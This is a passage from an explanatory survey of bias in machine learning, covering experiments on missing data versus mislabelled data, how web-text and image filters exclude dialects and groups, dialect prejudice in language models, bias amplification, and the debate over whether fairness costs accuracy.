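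The models did not receive the protected attribute as a feature, and their training did not reward fairness. The table gives results for neural networks on the medical images and for logistic regression, one of three standard methods the researchers used, on the other datasets. It shows the equal opportunity gap, so 0.08 for women in Adult means that the share of high earners the model correctly identified was 8 percentage points lower among women than among men. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the original data. The last column shows how well the other features predict the protected attribute, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

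| Dataset and group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women | 0.08 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.55* | 0.93 |
| Adult: unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.63* | 0.99 |
| COMPAS: Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime: non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67* | 0.98 |
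| Folktables: non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit: people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays: women | 0.01 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.48* | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images: dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.28* | 0.89 |

The Adult dataset contains records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Removing all the women widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. But removing 80% of them widened it only to 0.09, so the model learned nearly as much from the remaining fifth as from the full set. This fits the hair-length example, in which the first data points from a group matter most.

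In COMPAS, a set of US criminal justice records, the task is to predict who will not reoffend. Removing every Black defendant narrowed the gap only from 0.17 to 0.16. In Folktables, where the task is to predict who has a job, the equivalent removal did not change the gap. The patterns that a model learned from white people in these datasets evidently carried over well enough to everyone else.

Removing unmarried people from the Adult training data narrowed the gap for them. In the original data, only 7% of them earned more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people, so a model that could infer marital status learned to predict low incomes for unmarried people. A model trained without them relied less on this pattern and correctly identified 37% of unmarried high earners, up from 29%.

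### Wrong labels and strong proxies

Flipping labels usually did more damage. In Adult, flipping 20% of women's positive labels widened the gap to 0.21, as much as removing all the women did. Flipping all of them widened it to 0.55, and the model correctly identified only 5% of high-earning women, compared with 60% of high-earning men. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasized underrepresentation in training data and that label bias matters more.

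This is a reasonable reading of the results as a whole, but it depends on how much of each bias one compares. On Adult, the other two methods performed worse with a total absence of women. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, removing all the women widened the gap from 0.10 to 0.30, while flipping 20% of the women's positive labels widened it to 0.20. The average result is therefore weak reassurance for a developer whose data contain no women.

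Label bias did the most harm where the proxies were strong. As in the previous section's hiring example, a model applies the error to one group alone if it can infer who belongs to that group, and otherwise spreads it over everyone. Flipping all the labels pushed the gap to between 0.48 and 0.67 in the four settings with the strongest proxies, but the gap ended at 0.15 and 0.09 in the two with the weakest.

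The researchers tested this explanation by deleting features from the Adult dataset, starting with the best predictor of sex. As they cut the features from 13 to 5, the strength of the proxies fell from 0.93 to 0.56, and flipped labels had less effect on the gap. They also proposed measures for detecting each type of bias in a dataset.

A small gap between groups can still hide a lot of harm. When the researchers flipped all the positive labels of Black defendants in COMPAS, the gap was 0.15, slightly smaller than with the original data. But the model recognised only 7% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%, and only 22% of the white ones, down from 85%. It could not easily tell the groups apart, so the wrong labels for one group made its predictions much worse for both. A third type of model, a support vector classifier, recognised none of the defendants who did not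 reoffend in either group, so its gap was zero.

### Is it better to leave a group out?

A model might do better without a group's data than with data in which a fifth of the group's positive labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues compared the two directly and report that leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight settings. Most of these differences could be noise, since only one, a reduction of 0.13 for unmarried people in Adult, was more than twice its standard deviation. The count of six is also uncertain, because the paper's separate results, in the table above, show smaller gaps without the group in the two exceptions as well, COMPAS and the chest X-rays.

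The share of deserving people in the disadvantaged group whom the model identifies is a clearer measure, because it doesn't depend on how the other group fares. In the paper, this share was higher with the group left out in seven of the eight settings, although several of the differences are tiny. In COMPAS, it was 72% with Black defendants left out and 55% with a fifth of their positive labels flipped. For unmarried people in Adult, the shares were 37% and 22%. Some of this improvement may come from the model giving more positive predictions, including wrong ones.

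This doesn't make exclusion a good remedy, because these experiments compared it only with training on labels known to be wrong. A developer who knows the labels are wrong can try to correct them.

### Medical images

The chest X-rays show how the two faults compare in a medical system. The dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health, covers 30,805 patients, and the researchers used one image from each. They trained a neural network to detect a range of conditions, such as pneumonia. Women made up 46% of the patients, so removing them took away nearly half the training data. Even so, the gap widened only from 0.01 to 0.06. The share of women's cases that the network detected, averaged across the conditions, fell from 44% to 39%.

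When a fifth of women's positive labels were flipped, the model detected 40% of women's cases, almost the same as when it was trained without any women's X-rays. The gap between men and women was larger, at 9 percentage points, because detection among men rose to 49%. Removing the proxies for sex was also impractical, since a neural network could predict a patient's sex from the X-ray almost perfectly.

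The skin images give a more mixed result. Removing dark-skinned patients, who made up 14% of the set, did not significantly change the equal opportunity gap. But it did shift the gap in balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success at recognising people with and without the condition, from 1 percentage point in favour of patients with dark skin to 3 points against them. The finding that representation hardly matters therefore depends partly on the measure.

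### How far the results reach

Ceccon and colleagues call their test data unbiased, meaning only that they did not alter them. The original labels may already be wrong. The COMPAS labels omit offences that nobody discovered, and the X-ray labels may contain errors because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. If the original labels understate how many people in a group deserve a positive result, a model trained without that group could be closer to the truth, and the test would count some of its correct answers as mistakes.

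Each experiment also divided people into just two groups, and none looked at a combination such as dark-skinned women, for whom the programs in *Gender Shades* performed worst. The experiments on skin images put Fitzpatrick type IV in the lighter group, whereas *Gender Shades* counts it as darker.

Five of the seven datasets are tables of recorded facts, such as education and working hours. These facts often relate to the outcome in similar ways across groups, so a model can learn about one group from another's records. This is less likely with language. A model trained only on English learns little about how to write Welsh, however good its English is. Faces probably lie in between, but these experiments don't show how much worse a face recognition system performs when its training data lack a group.

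### When adding people helps

Adding examples from a group helps when the features mean something different for that group and the model is able to learn the difference but has had too few examples to do so. The labels also have to be correct, as they presumably were for Suresh and Guttag's smile detector but not for their hiring model.

A developer can check whether more data would help by repeating the Adult experiment on their own data, training the model on a fifth of the group's examples, then half, then all of them. If performance for the group is still rising when all the examples are used, collecting more is likely to help. If it levelled off early, as it did for women in Adult, any remaining gap has another cause.

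This check requires test data with enough members of the group and trustworthy labels. Ceccon and colleagues therefore recommend that developers with little high-quality data on a disadvantaged group use it for testing before they use it for training. They also warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Even a careful check will mislead if the test labels have the same fault as the training labels, as they would have if the health-care study had used costs as its test labels.

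## What web filters discard and what large models learn from the rest

The datasets in the previous section were small enough for someone to decide who should be in them. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, train on hundreds of billions of words from the web, and nobody chooses those page by page. Much of the web is useless for training, including menus, computer code, spam, pornography and thousands of copies of the same privacy policy. Developers use automatic filters to discard most of it, so how much of a group's writing reaches a model depends on the filters as well as on what the group has published.

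### From web page to training data

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a new snapshot of the web about once a month. They then apply some or all of these steps, in varying order:

- *Language detection.* A program estimates the probability that a page is in English, or whichever language the developers want, and they drop pages below a cut-off.
- *Simple rules.* These remove text that doesn't look like prose, such as lines without a full stop or pages with fewer than five sentences.
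- *Blocklists.* Any page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms goes.
- *Quality classifiers.* A model scores each page by its likeness to text that the developers consider good, and most low-scoring pages go.
- *Deduplication.* Repeated text stays in only once.

*Quality filters* are rules or models that developers use to select web text or images for training. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, a quality classifier and deduplication cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* itself examines C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Dodge, Sap and colleagues built versions of C4 with and without its blocklist of banned words to measure that filter's effect.

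### Word lists

The blocklist began as a way to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In C4 it removed 30 million of 395 million documents. That is 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 documents removed by the blocklist by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, law or politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. The blocklist therefore removed some harmless pages, although most of that small sample was the kind of material its users wanted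 to exclude.

The blocklist also removed a larger share of documents in some dialects than in others. African American English has its own grammar, so "he be driving", for example, means that he drives regularly. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a classifier trained on tweets and found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, and 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans.

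But the blocklist isn't the main reason the dialect is so rare in C4. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) put its share at 0.07% of documents with the blocklist and 0.11%, or about one in 900, without it. Either people publish little in the dialect on the sites that Common Crawl visits, or the earlier steps had already removed it.

Even these shares are probably too high. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to check texts that the dialect classifier had selected. Of the texts it classified with at least 90% confidence, only 23% had recognisable features of African American English. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the 42% may have been such lists too.

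### Likeness as a measure of quality

A quality classifier needs examples of good text, and somebody has to choose them. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description. They took 240 million words of reference text in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They set these against 240 million words of random web text, and a computer found the weights that best separated the two:

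score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

Each *x* records how often a word or short phrase occurs on a page. Its weight *w* is positive if the phrase suggests the reference text and negative if it suggests the random text, and *b* is a constant. The score runs from 0 to 1. The classifier told the two kinds of text apart 92% of the time. The score doesn't measure whether a page is true or useful, so a good page that shares little vocabulary with encyclopedias, books and news will get a low score.

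To find out whose writing such a filter keeps, the researchers ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools, which they could match to census data. Scores were modestly higher for larger schools and for schools in urban, wealthy or well-educated areas. A score one percentage point higher was associated with either a doubling of local house prices or an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees.

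The effects add up, however. One school might be in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another in an entirely rural county where 10% do. If the first also has eight times as many students and houses near it cost four times as much, the researchers' figures imply a gap of about 14 points between the schools' average scores.

Subject matter had a larger effect. Other things being equal, an opinion piece about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. School size, location and the other background characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. I suspect the filter mostly responds to topic and style, and that it disadvantages poorer and rural schools because their students write about different things.

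The scores also had little to do with what people usually mean by quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Across 12,100 essays from an English-language examination, the scores varied far more with the essay question than with the examiners' marks. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored below fan fiction.

A much broader test gave similar results to those for school newspapers, which are an unusual kind of writing. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. For most filters, they measured the effect of discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. A filter unrelated to occupation would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages, but the GPT-3-style classifier removed 33% of home inspectors'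 pages and 24% of estate agents'.

Which occupations scored highly depended on the classifier's reference text. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit gave high scores to game developers and software engineers, while one trained on Wikipedia gave them to composers and sopranos. The roles that the Wikipedia classifier removed most often included wedding planner, dental assistant and "mama". The researchers did not measure the effect on women, but these examples suggest it is worth measuring.

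Lucy and colleagues expected the filters to favour organisations, which can pay for professional writing, but individuals' pages did better. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and how its pages scored. Language detection did disadvantage some regions. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English-language site associated with East Asia as one associated with northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and on others the detector misread English text that contained foreign names. The study had already excluded pages that another detector classified as probably not English, so it may understate the problem.

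### Filtering pictures by their captions

Developers of image models use a similar method. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined the filter behind DataComp, a large collection of web images with captions. The filter uses CLIP, the model that links images with text, to convert each image and its caption into two lists of numbers, then measures how closely the lists match. DataComp's developers kept the best-matching 30% of image-caption pairs.

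When the researchers repeated this on 12.8 million pairs, captions mentioning gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those mentioning other groups. Captions in English passed 48% of the time, well above the average, as expected given that CLIP learned from English captions.

The filter also widened a gap that was already in the data. Among 11,000 pictures of a single face, commercial software classified 42% more as men than as women before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. The arithmetic is a multiplication:

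ratio after filtering = ratio before filtering × (men's pass rate ÷ women's pass rate)

Here the product is about 1.42 × 1.15 = 1.64. A small difference in pass rates can grow large over several filters. Four independent filters with the same bias would multiply the men's lead by 1.15⁴, or about 1.75. Lucy and colleagues tested their filters one at a time, but developers usually apply several in a row.

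Hong and colleagues call this widening "exclusion amplification", but they did not find it for every group. When they sorted the faces by resemblance to photographs of people who had stated their race, those grouped with Black people passed most often. Those grouped with white people, by far the largest group, had the second-lowest pass rate, above only those grouped with Asian people. The study also does not establish that CLIP responds to the people in the pictures, because some groups may appear more often on websites that write accurate captions.

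### Why developers keep these filters

Developers usually justify a filter by the benchmark scores of models trained on the data it keeps. DataComp's 30% cut-off came from comparing such scores on tests such as classifying photographs of objects. According to Deas and colleagues, most research on text data quality also defines quality by performance on broad benchmarks, including sets of academic exam questions.

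These benchmarks probably contain very little African American English, so keeping or removing the dialect would barely change a developer's score. Deas and colleagues suggest this as a likely incentive and did not measure it, but it follows from how developers choose filters. In this way, the pursuit of performance can entrench a bias that no developer wants.

Stricter filtering is not always more effective, even by developers' own measures. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which filtering aggressively with the GPT-3 classifier made the resulting models worse at downstream tasks. In that case, a developer had a reason unrelated to fairness to keep more varied text.

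### Do newer pipelines differ?

C4's blocklist and GPT-3's classifier are no longer recent. Deas and colleagues measured the share of African American English in 12 later corpora to see whether they treat it differently. The table lists some of these corpora, with the year each one's creators described it.

| Corpus | A model trained on it | Documents in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (2020) | T5 | 0.07% |
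| The Pile (2020) | GPT-J | 0.08% |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Falcon | 0.12% |
| Dolma (2024) | OLMo 1 | 0.12% |
| Olmo-mix (2024) | OLMo 2 | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | none listed | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama-v2 (2024) | none listed | 0.18% |

The dialect's share of the training data fell by a factor of six from the first OLMo model to the second. The share is highest in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and lowest in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. All these figures come from the same dialect classifier, so they are more reliable for comparing corpora than for estimating how much of the dialect each one contains.

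Newer filters tend to be trained models, including language models that rate each page. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of texts that the dialect classifier assigned to African American English and to mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, so formal reference text doesn't always put the dialect at a disadvantage.

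This result may partly reflect text length and misidentified dialect. The African American English texts averaged 510 words and the others 785, and filters often score longer pages higher. The researchers chose texts that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be African American English, but native speakers who checked such texts from C4 for the study had recognised the dialect in fewer than a third of them. Some of the rejected texts were probably not African American English.

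The newest of these corpora date from 2024, and the leading companies do not release their own. Outsiders can therefore check open pipelines but not those behind the models most people use.

Collecting more text in the dialect may not be the right solution either. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, though they may still want chatbots to understand them when they write in the dialect. Some people would also rather keep their writing out of training data.

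### What a model can learn from what remains

The little African American English that survives filtering is often a poor sample of the dialect. In C4, at least 12% of the documents that a classifier labeled as African American English overlapped with rap lyrics. Native speakers thought that 51% of the texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those texts did not seem to be written by a human, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

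So a model could, in principle, associate the dialect with whatever appears around these texts. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for such associations in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise technique from linguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They gave language models written tweets, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the same tweets in mainstream English. They then asked the models what the writer of each tweet was like, without mentioning race.

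For each adjective, the method compares two probabilities:

association = average of log (probability of the adjective after the African American English text ÷ its probability after the mainstream text)

A positive value means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. The researchers used 2,019 tweets with translations, plus a sample of tweets that did not match in meaning across the dialects. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

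The adjectives that GPT-2 linked most strongly with African American English were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Three of these were also among the five that a 1933 study of American stereotypes recorded for African Americans. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but its top five for the dialect included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant".

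The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) also tested models on hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for mainstream English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases respectively. No court would decide a case this way, so the experiment measures an association rather than the harm a working system would do. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so the associations were not just a reaction to dialects in general or to unusual spelling.

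Hofmann and colleagues infer that the models learned this bias from web text, but they do not test it. It is the obvious explanation, because such text includes both ordinary prejudice and parodies of Black speech. To show the link, someone would have to train the same model with and without the suspect text, as Ceccon and colleagues did with much smaller datasets.

Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model trained on C4 tended to give Jewish people favourable roles and Arab people unfavourable ones. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The model's behaviour is consistent with this difference, but the researchers say they have not shown that one caused the other.

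If the link is real, collecting more text will not necessarily help. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted African American English better but had stronger negative associations with it. In the earlier hiring model, adding more examples with the same faulty ratings likewise changed nothing.

### What later training changes

After learning from web text, most models are trained further on human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which ones people prefer. Developers then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its answers highly, partly to stop it from producing offensive statements.

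Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had not had this training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had. They rated the adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the training teaches models to conceal racism. A more cautious reading is that the training changes only the behavior it targets. People who compare answers will notice an insult to a named group, but probably not a slightly lower opinion of someone who drops a verb. The comparison also involves only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

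Reward models could make matters worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that they often score texts in African American English lower and are on average 4% less accurate on them, and describes this as steering conversations towards mainstream English.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet in the 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured bias by dividing the average difference between the two versions' ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

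When the models rated the tweets separately, most effects were small to medium, and nearly all favoured mainstream English. The largest were for traits such as articulation, at about 0.6 to 0.7. When the models saw both versions side by side, the differences generally grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, though some other versions of Llama did not show the same increase. This matters because an employer who uses a model to rank applicants asks it to compare them.

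Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the side-by-side differences even larger. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models gave positive responses when race was explicit. But the tests differ, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect, which later training may not have covered.

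The researchers also tried to remove the bias from Llama-3.1-8B by training it to give the African American English version of a tweet the same score it had given the mainstream version. When the model rated the two versions separately, the training reduced the difference for half of the traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When the model compared them side by side, the training reduced the difference for four traits and increased it for eight. The three main models all date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

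### Older men, younger women

Stereotypes about intelligence or character can rarely be checked against an agreed truth, but those about age are easier to check. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared nearly 1.4 million online images and videos with the US census. The census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work, but women looked younger than men on every platform in the study, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube.

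In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year studied, but in Google's images the men were older. These images therefore misrepresent the world rather than just recording its inequality, a distinction drawn at the start. Pictures of celebrities differ because the researchers had their real ages. Women on the film database IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men, and this gap accurately reflects who becomes famous.

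Nine language models trained on internet text showed the same association. In GPT-2, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. DataComp's image filter could add to the distortion because it passed pictures of older women less often than those of older men, while the reverse was true at the youngest ages.

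Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, and it rated older men most highly when it evaluated the CVs (Nature Asia, 2025). The women's CVs also showed less experience, even when the starting information was the same, and the researchers criticise companies for relying on simplistic filters (Stanford University, 2025). The model's behaviour again matches the data, but the link is an inference because OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data.

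### When the preference runs the other way

Other hiring experiments have found models favouring the groups that employers have historically rejected. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then swapped the names. The models chose the candidate with the woman's name about 57% of the time. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added realistic details about the employer to the instructions. Where a bias then appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

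These results don't necessarily conflict with the others. In Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT wrote the CVs and could give men and women different careers, while Rozado held the CVs constant. The signal also matters. Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback had made the associations more positive when the question was directly about African Americans, but negative associations remained when the signal was dialect, which is less obvious. A name is more like the direct question because it identifies a group openly.

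If that explanation is right, the same model could favour an applicant because of her name and mark her down for the way she writes. An employer who tested the model only by swapping names would find the first bias and miss the second.

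## Optimising average accuracy, and whether fairness costs accuracy

A web filter can discard most of a dialect without lowering a developer's benchmark score if the benchmark contains little of that dialect. Training has a similar weakness. A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how wrong it is on the training data. Developers usually minimise the average loss over all examples, which is a weighted sum:

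average loss = sum over groups of (group's share of the data × group's loss)

Suppose a majority makes up 90% of the data and a minority 10%, and a change to the model cuts the majority's error rate by 1 percentage point but raises the minority's by 5. The average error falls by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points, so a developer who looks only at the average keeps the change. A one-point improvement for the majority outweighs any increase in the minority's error rate of less than nine points. If the minority made up 3% of the data, it would outweigh an increase of up to 32 points.

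Optimising average accuracy does not have to harm the minority. If a model can fit both groups well, doing so gives the lowest average loss. The classifier that predicted sex from hair length couldn't fit both because it applied a single rule to two groups. A more flexible model could, but training may stop before it does.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses this delay. It splits the total loss *L* into the majority's part *L*₁ and the minority's part *L*₀. When *L*₀ is small enough, each model that minimises *L* is close to one that minimises *L*₁ alone and so takes no account of the minority's data. The distance between their parameters is at most 4τ/δ, where τ limits how strongly the minority's data can pull on the parameters and δ measures how sharply the majority's loss curves near its minimum. Training may take a long time to get near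 the majority-only model, and it can then stall there because the remaining pull on the parameters is weak.

To measure the delay, the researchers trained an image classifier on the majority alone, then continued with all the data, of which the minority made up about 3%. The model needed another 469 epochs (complete passes through the data) on average to reach the version that took the minority into account, although its parameters changed by only 0.6%. Bachoc and colleagues describe a few hundred epochs as a standard training budget. Ordinary training includes the minority from the start, so it may not need this much extra time, but a developer who stops when average performance levels off could still stop too early.

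### Bias amplification

A model can also make a gap in its data wider, which researchers call *bias amplification*. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated marking, measures it by comparing the share of high scores among students who are still learning English with the share among other students:

amplification = gap in the model's predictions − gap in the training data

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured how much a model amplified the gender bias in its training data. The model named the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. Across all activities, the majority sex's share was on average 5 percentage points higher in the predictions than in the training data, and 7.2 points higher for activities where that share was already above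 70%.

Optimising accuracy can produce this result. If a model can't tell whether a cook is a man or a woman, it will be right 67% of the time by always answering "woman". If it instead answered "woman" at random in 67% of cases, matching the data, it would be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). A model that was unsure about half the photographs and always guessed "woman" for those would report about 16% men. The cut-off in the hiring example worked the same way, turning a 12-point gap in the labels into the rejection of everyone in group B.

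Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to keep the ratio of men to women for each activity, as far as possible, within 5 points of the ratio in the training data. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of performance, so the amplification they removed had contributed very little to the model's score. But the correction was partial, and men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%.

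Amplification also depends on how developers train a model. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) used an artificial image task in which the researchers could control the bias. Amplification tended to rise with the bias in the training set, and it was lower when the training set was very small or very large. When a picture's group was easier to recognise than its class, models amplified the bias heavily early in training. The study suggests that developers could reduce amplification substantially by carefully choosing the model's size and training time.

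The settings developers choose after training can also affect bias in image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. A procedure called a sampler controls the steps, and developers commonly tune it for image quality and speed. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found that changing the sampler's settings could amplify or reduce bias without changing the trained model. One setting makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, which usually improves quality and reduces variety. The researchers expected that increasing it would favour the typical case, such as a male surgeon.

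Roos and colleagues also warn against calling every stereotyped picture amplification. Comparing a generator's pictures of surgeons with the real workforce does not show whether the generator exaggerated the bias in its training data or just reproduced it. They cite a study of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on detailed captions but tested with short, gender-neutral prompts. Much of the apparent amplification disappeared once the study accounted for that difference, but some remained.

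### The case that fairness costs accuracy

If optimising accuracy can widen gaps between groups, closing them might reduce accuracy. In *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, Menon and Williamson (2018) ask how accurate a classifier can be at a given level of fairness. They wrote in their 2017 preprint that "demanding more fairness can never improve performance". If a developer has already found the most accurate possible model for a dataset, adding a fairness requirement rules out some models and adds no new ones, so the best remaining model can be no more accurate than the original.

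They also derive what the best model does under such a requirement. For equal selection rates, it accepts an applicant if

η − *c* > λ × (γ − *c′*)

Here η is the applicant's chance of being qualified, *c* is the ordinary cut-off, and γ is the applicant's chance of belonging to the advantaged group. The number λ sets the strength of the fairness requirement, and *c′* is a reference value for γ. When λ is zero, this is the ordinary rule. As λ grows, the effective cut-off rises for people who probably belong to the advantaged group and falls for people who probably don't. If the model knows each person's group, the rule amounts to a separate cut-off for each group.

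The loss in performance is the sum of |η − *c*| over everyone whose decision changes, divided by the number of applicants. Reversing a decision about someone just below the cut-off therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while accepting someone with very little chance of being qualified adds a lot. There is no loss if the most accurate model already meets the fairness requirement. This is more likely when the features reveal little about a person's group, or when qualifications and group membership follow different patterns.

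*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the smallest possible loss of accuracy from fairness on real datasets, using labels that give probabilities instead of a yes or no. Its estimates are lower than those of several recent methods, which suggests that some of the loss people attribute to fairness comes from the methods used to achieve it.

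### Accuracy against which labels?

Menon and Williamson's argument holds for whatever labels the developer uses to measure accuracy. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021), accuracy usually means "label alignment", the share of predictions that match the recorded labels. If a lender once marked creditworthy Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that repeats the error scores as more accurate against those labels.

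In the hiring example, 60% of each group are qualified, but the data list only 48% of group B as qualified. The table shows how often each decision about group B is correct.

| Decision about group B | Scored on recorded labels | Scored on true qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 52% | 40% |
| Accept everyone | 48% | 60% |

The employer accepts everyone in group A either way and is correct for 60% of them. Over both groups, accepting group B lowers accuracy from 56% to 54% on the recorded labels but raises it from 50% to 60% on true qualifications. An employer with only the recorded labels would report that equal treatment lowered accuracy by 2 points, when it actually raised it by 10.

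Favier and colleagues call the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false when the test data have the same bias as the training data. They describe an experiment by Wick and colleagues, who created an artificial dataset with equal success rates across groups and then added bias to it. Models trained on the biased version with a fairness correction were more accurate on the original data than models trained without one.

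Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it implies that fairness needs a justification and accuracy does not. One could equally talk about the "cost of accuracy". Their objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a particular set of labels is wrong.

#### The formal version

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, study a different fault. They assume that the labels are correct but that the features describe one group less clearly. They measure how well a group's features separate its qualified members from its unqualified ones with a quantity called Chernoff information:

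*C* = −min over *u* between 0 and 1 of log Σ *P*₀(*x*)^(1−*u*) × *P*₁(*x*)^*u*

Here *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the distributions of the features *x* among unqualified and qualified people. If they are identical, *C* is zero and the features cannot help tell the two groups apart. The higher *C* is, the fewer mistakes the best possible classifier makes.

Suppose the only feature is a test score, and half of each group is qualified. In group A, qualified people average 4 points and unqualified people 1. In group B, the averages are 3 and 1. Within each of these four sets of people, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so *C* is 1.125 for group A and 0.5 for group B. With the best cut-offs, 2.5 for A and 2 for B, the employer wrongly rejects 6.7% of qualified people in A and 15.9% in B.

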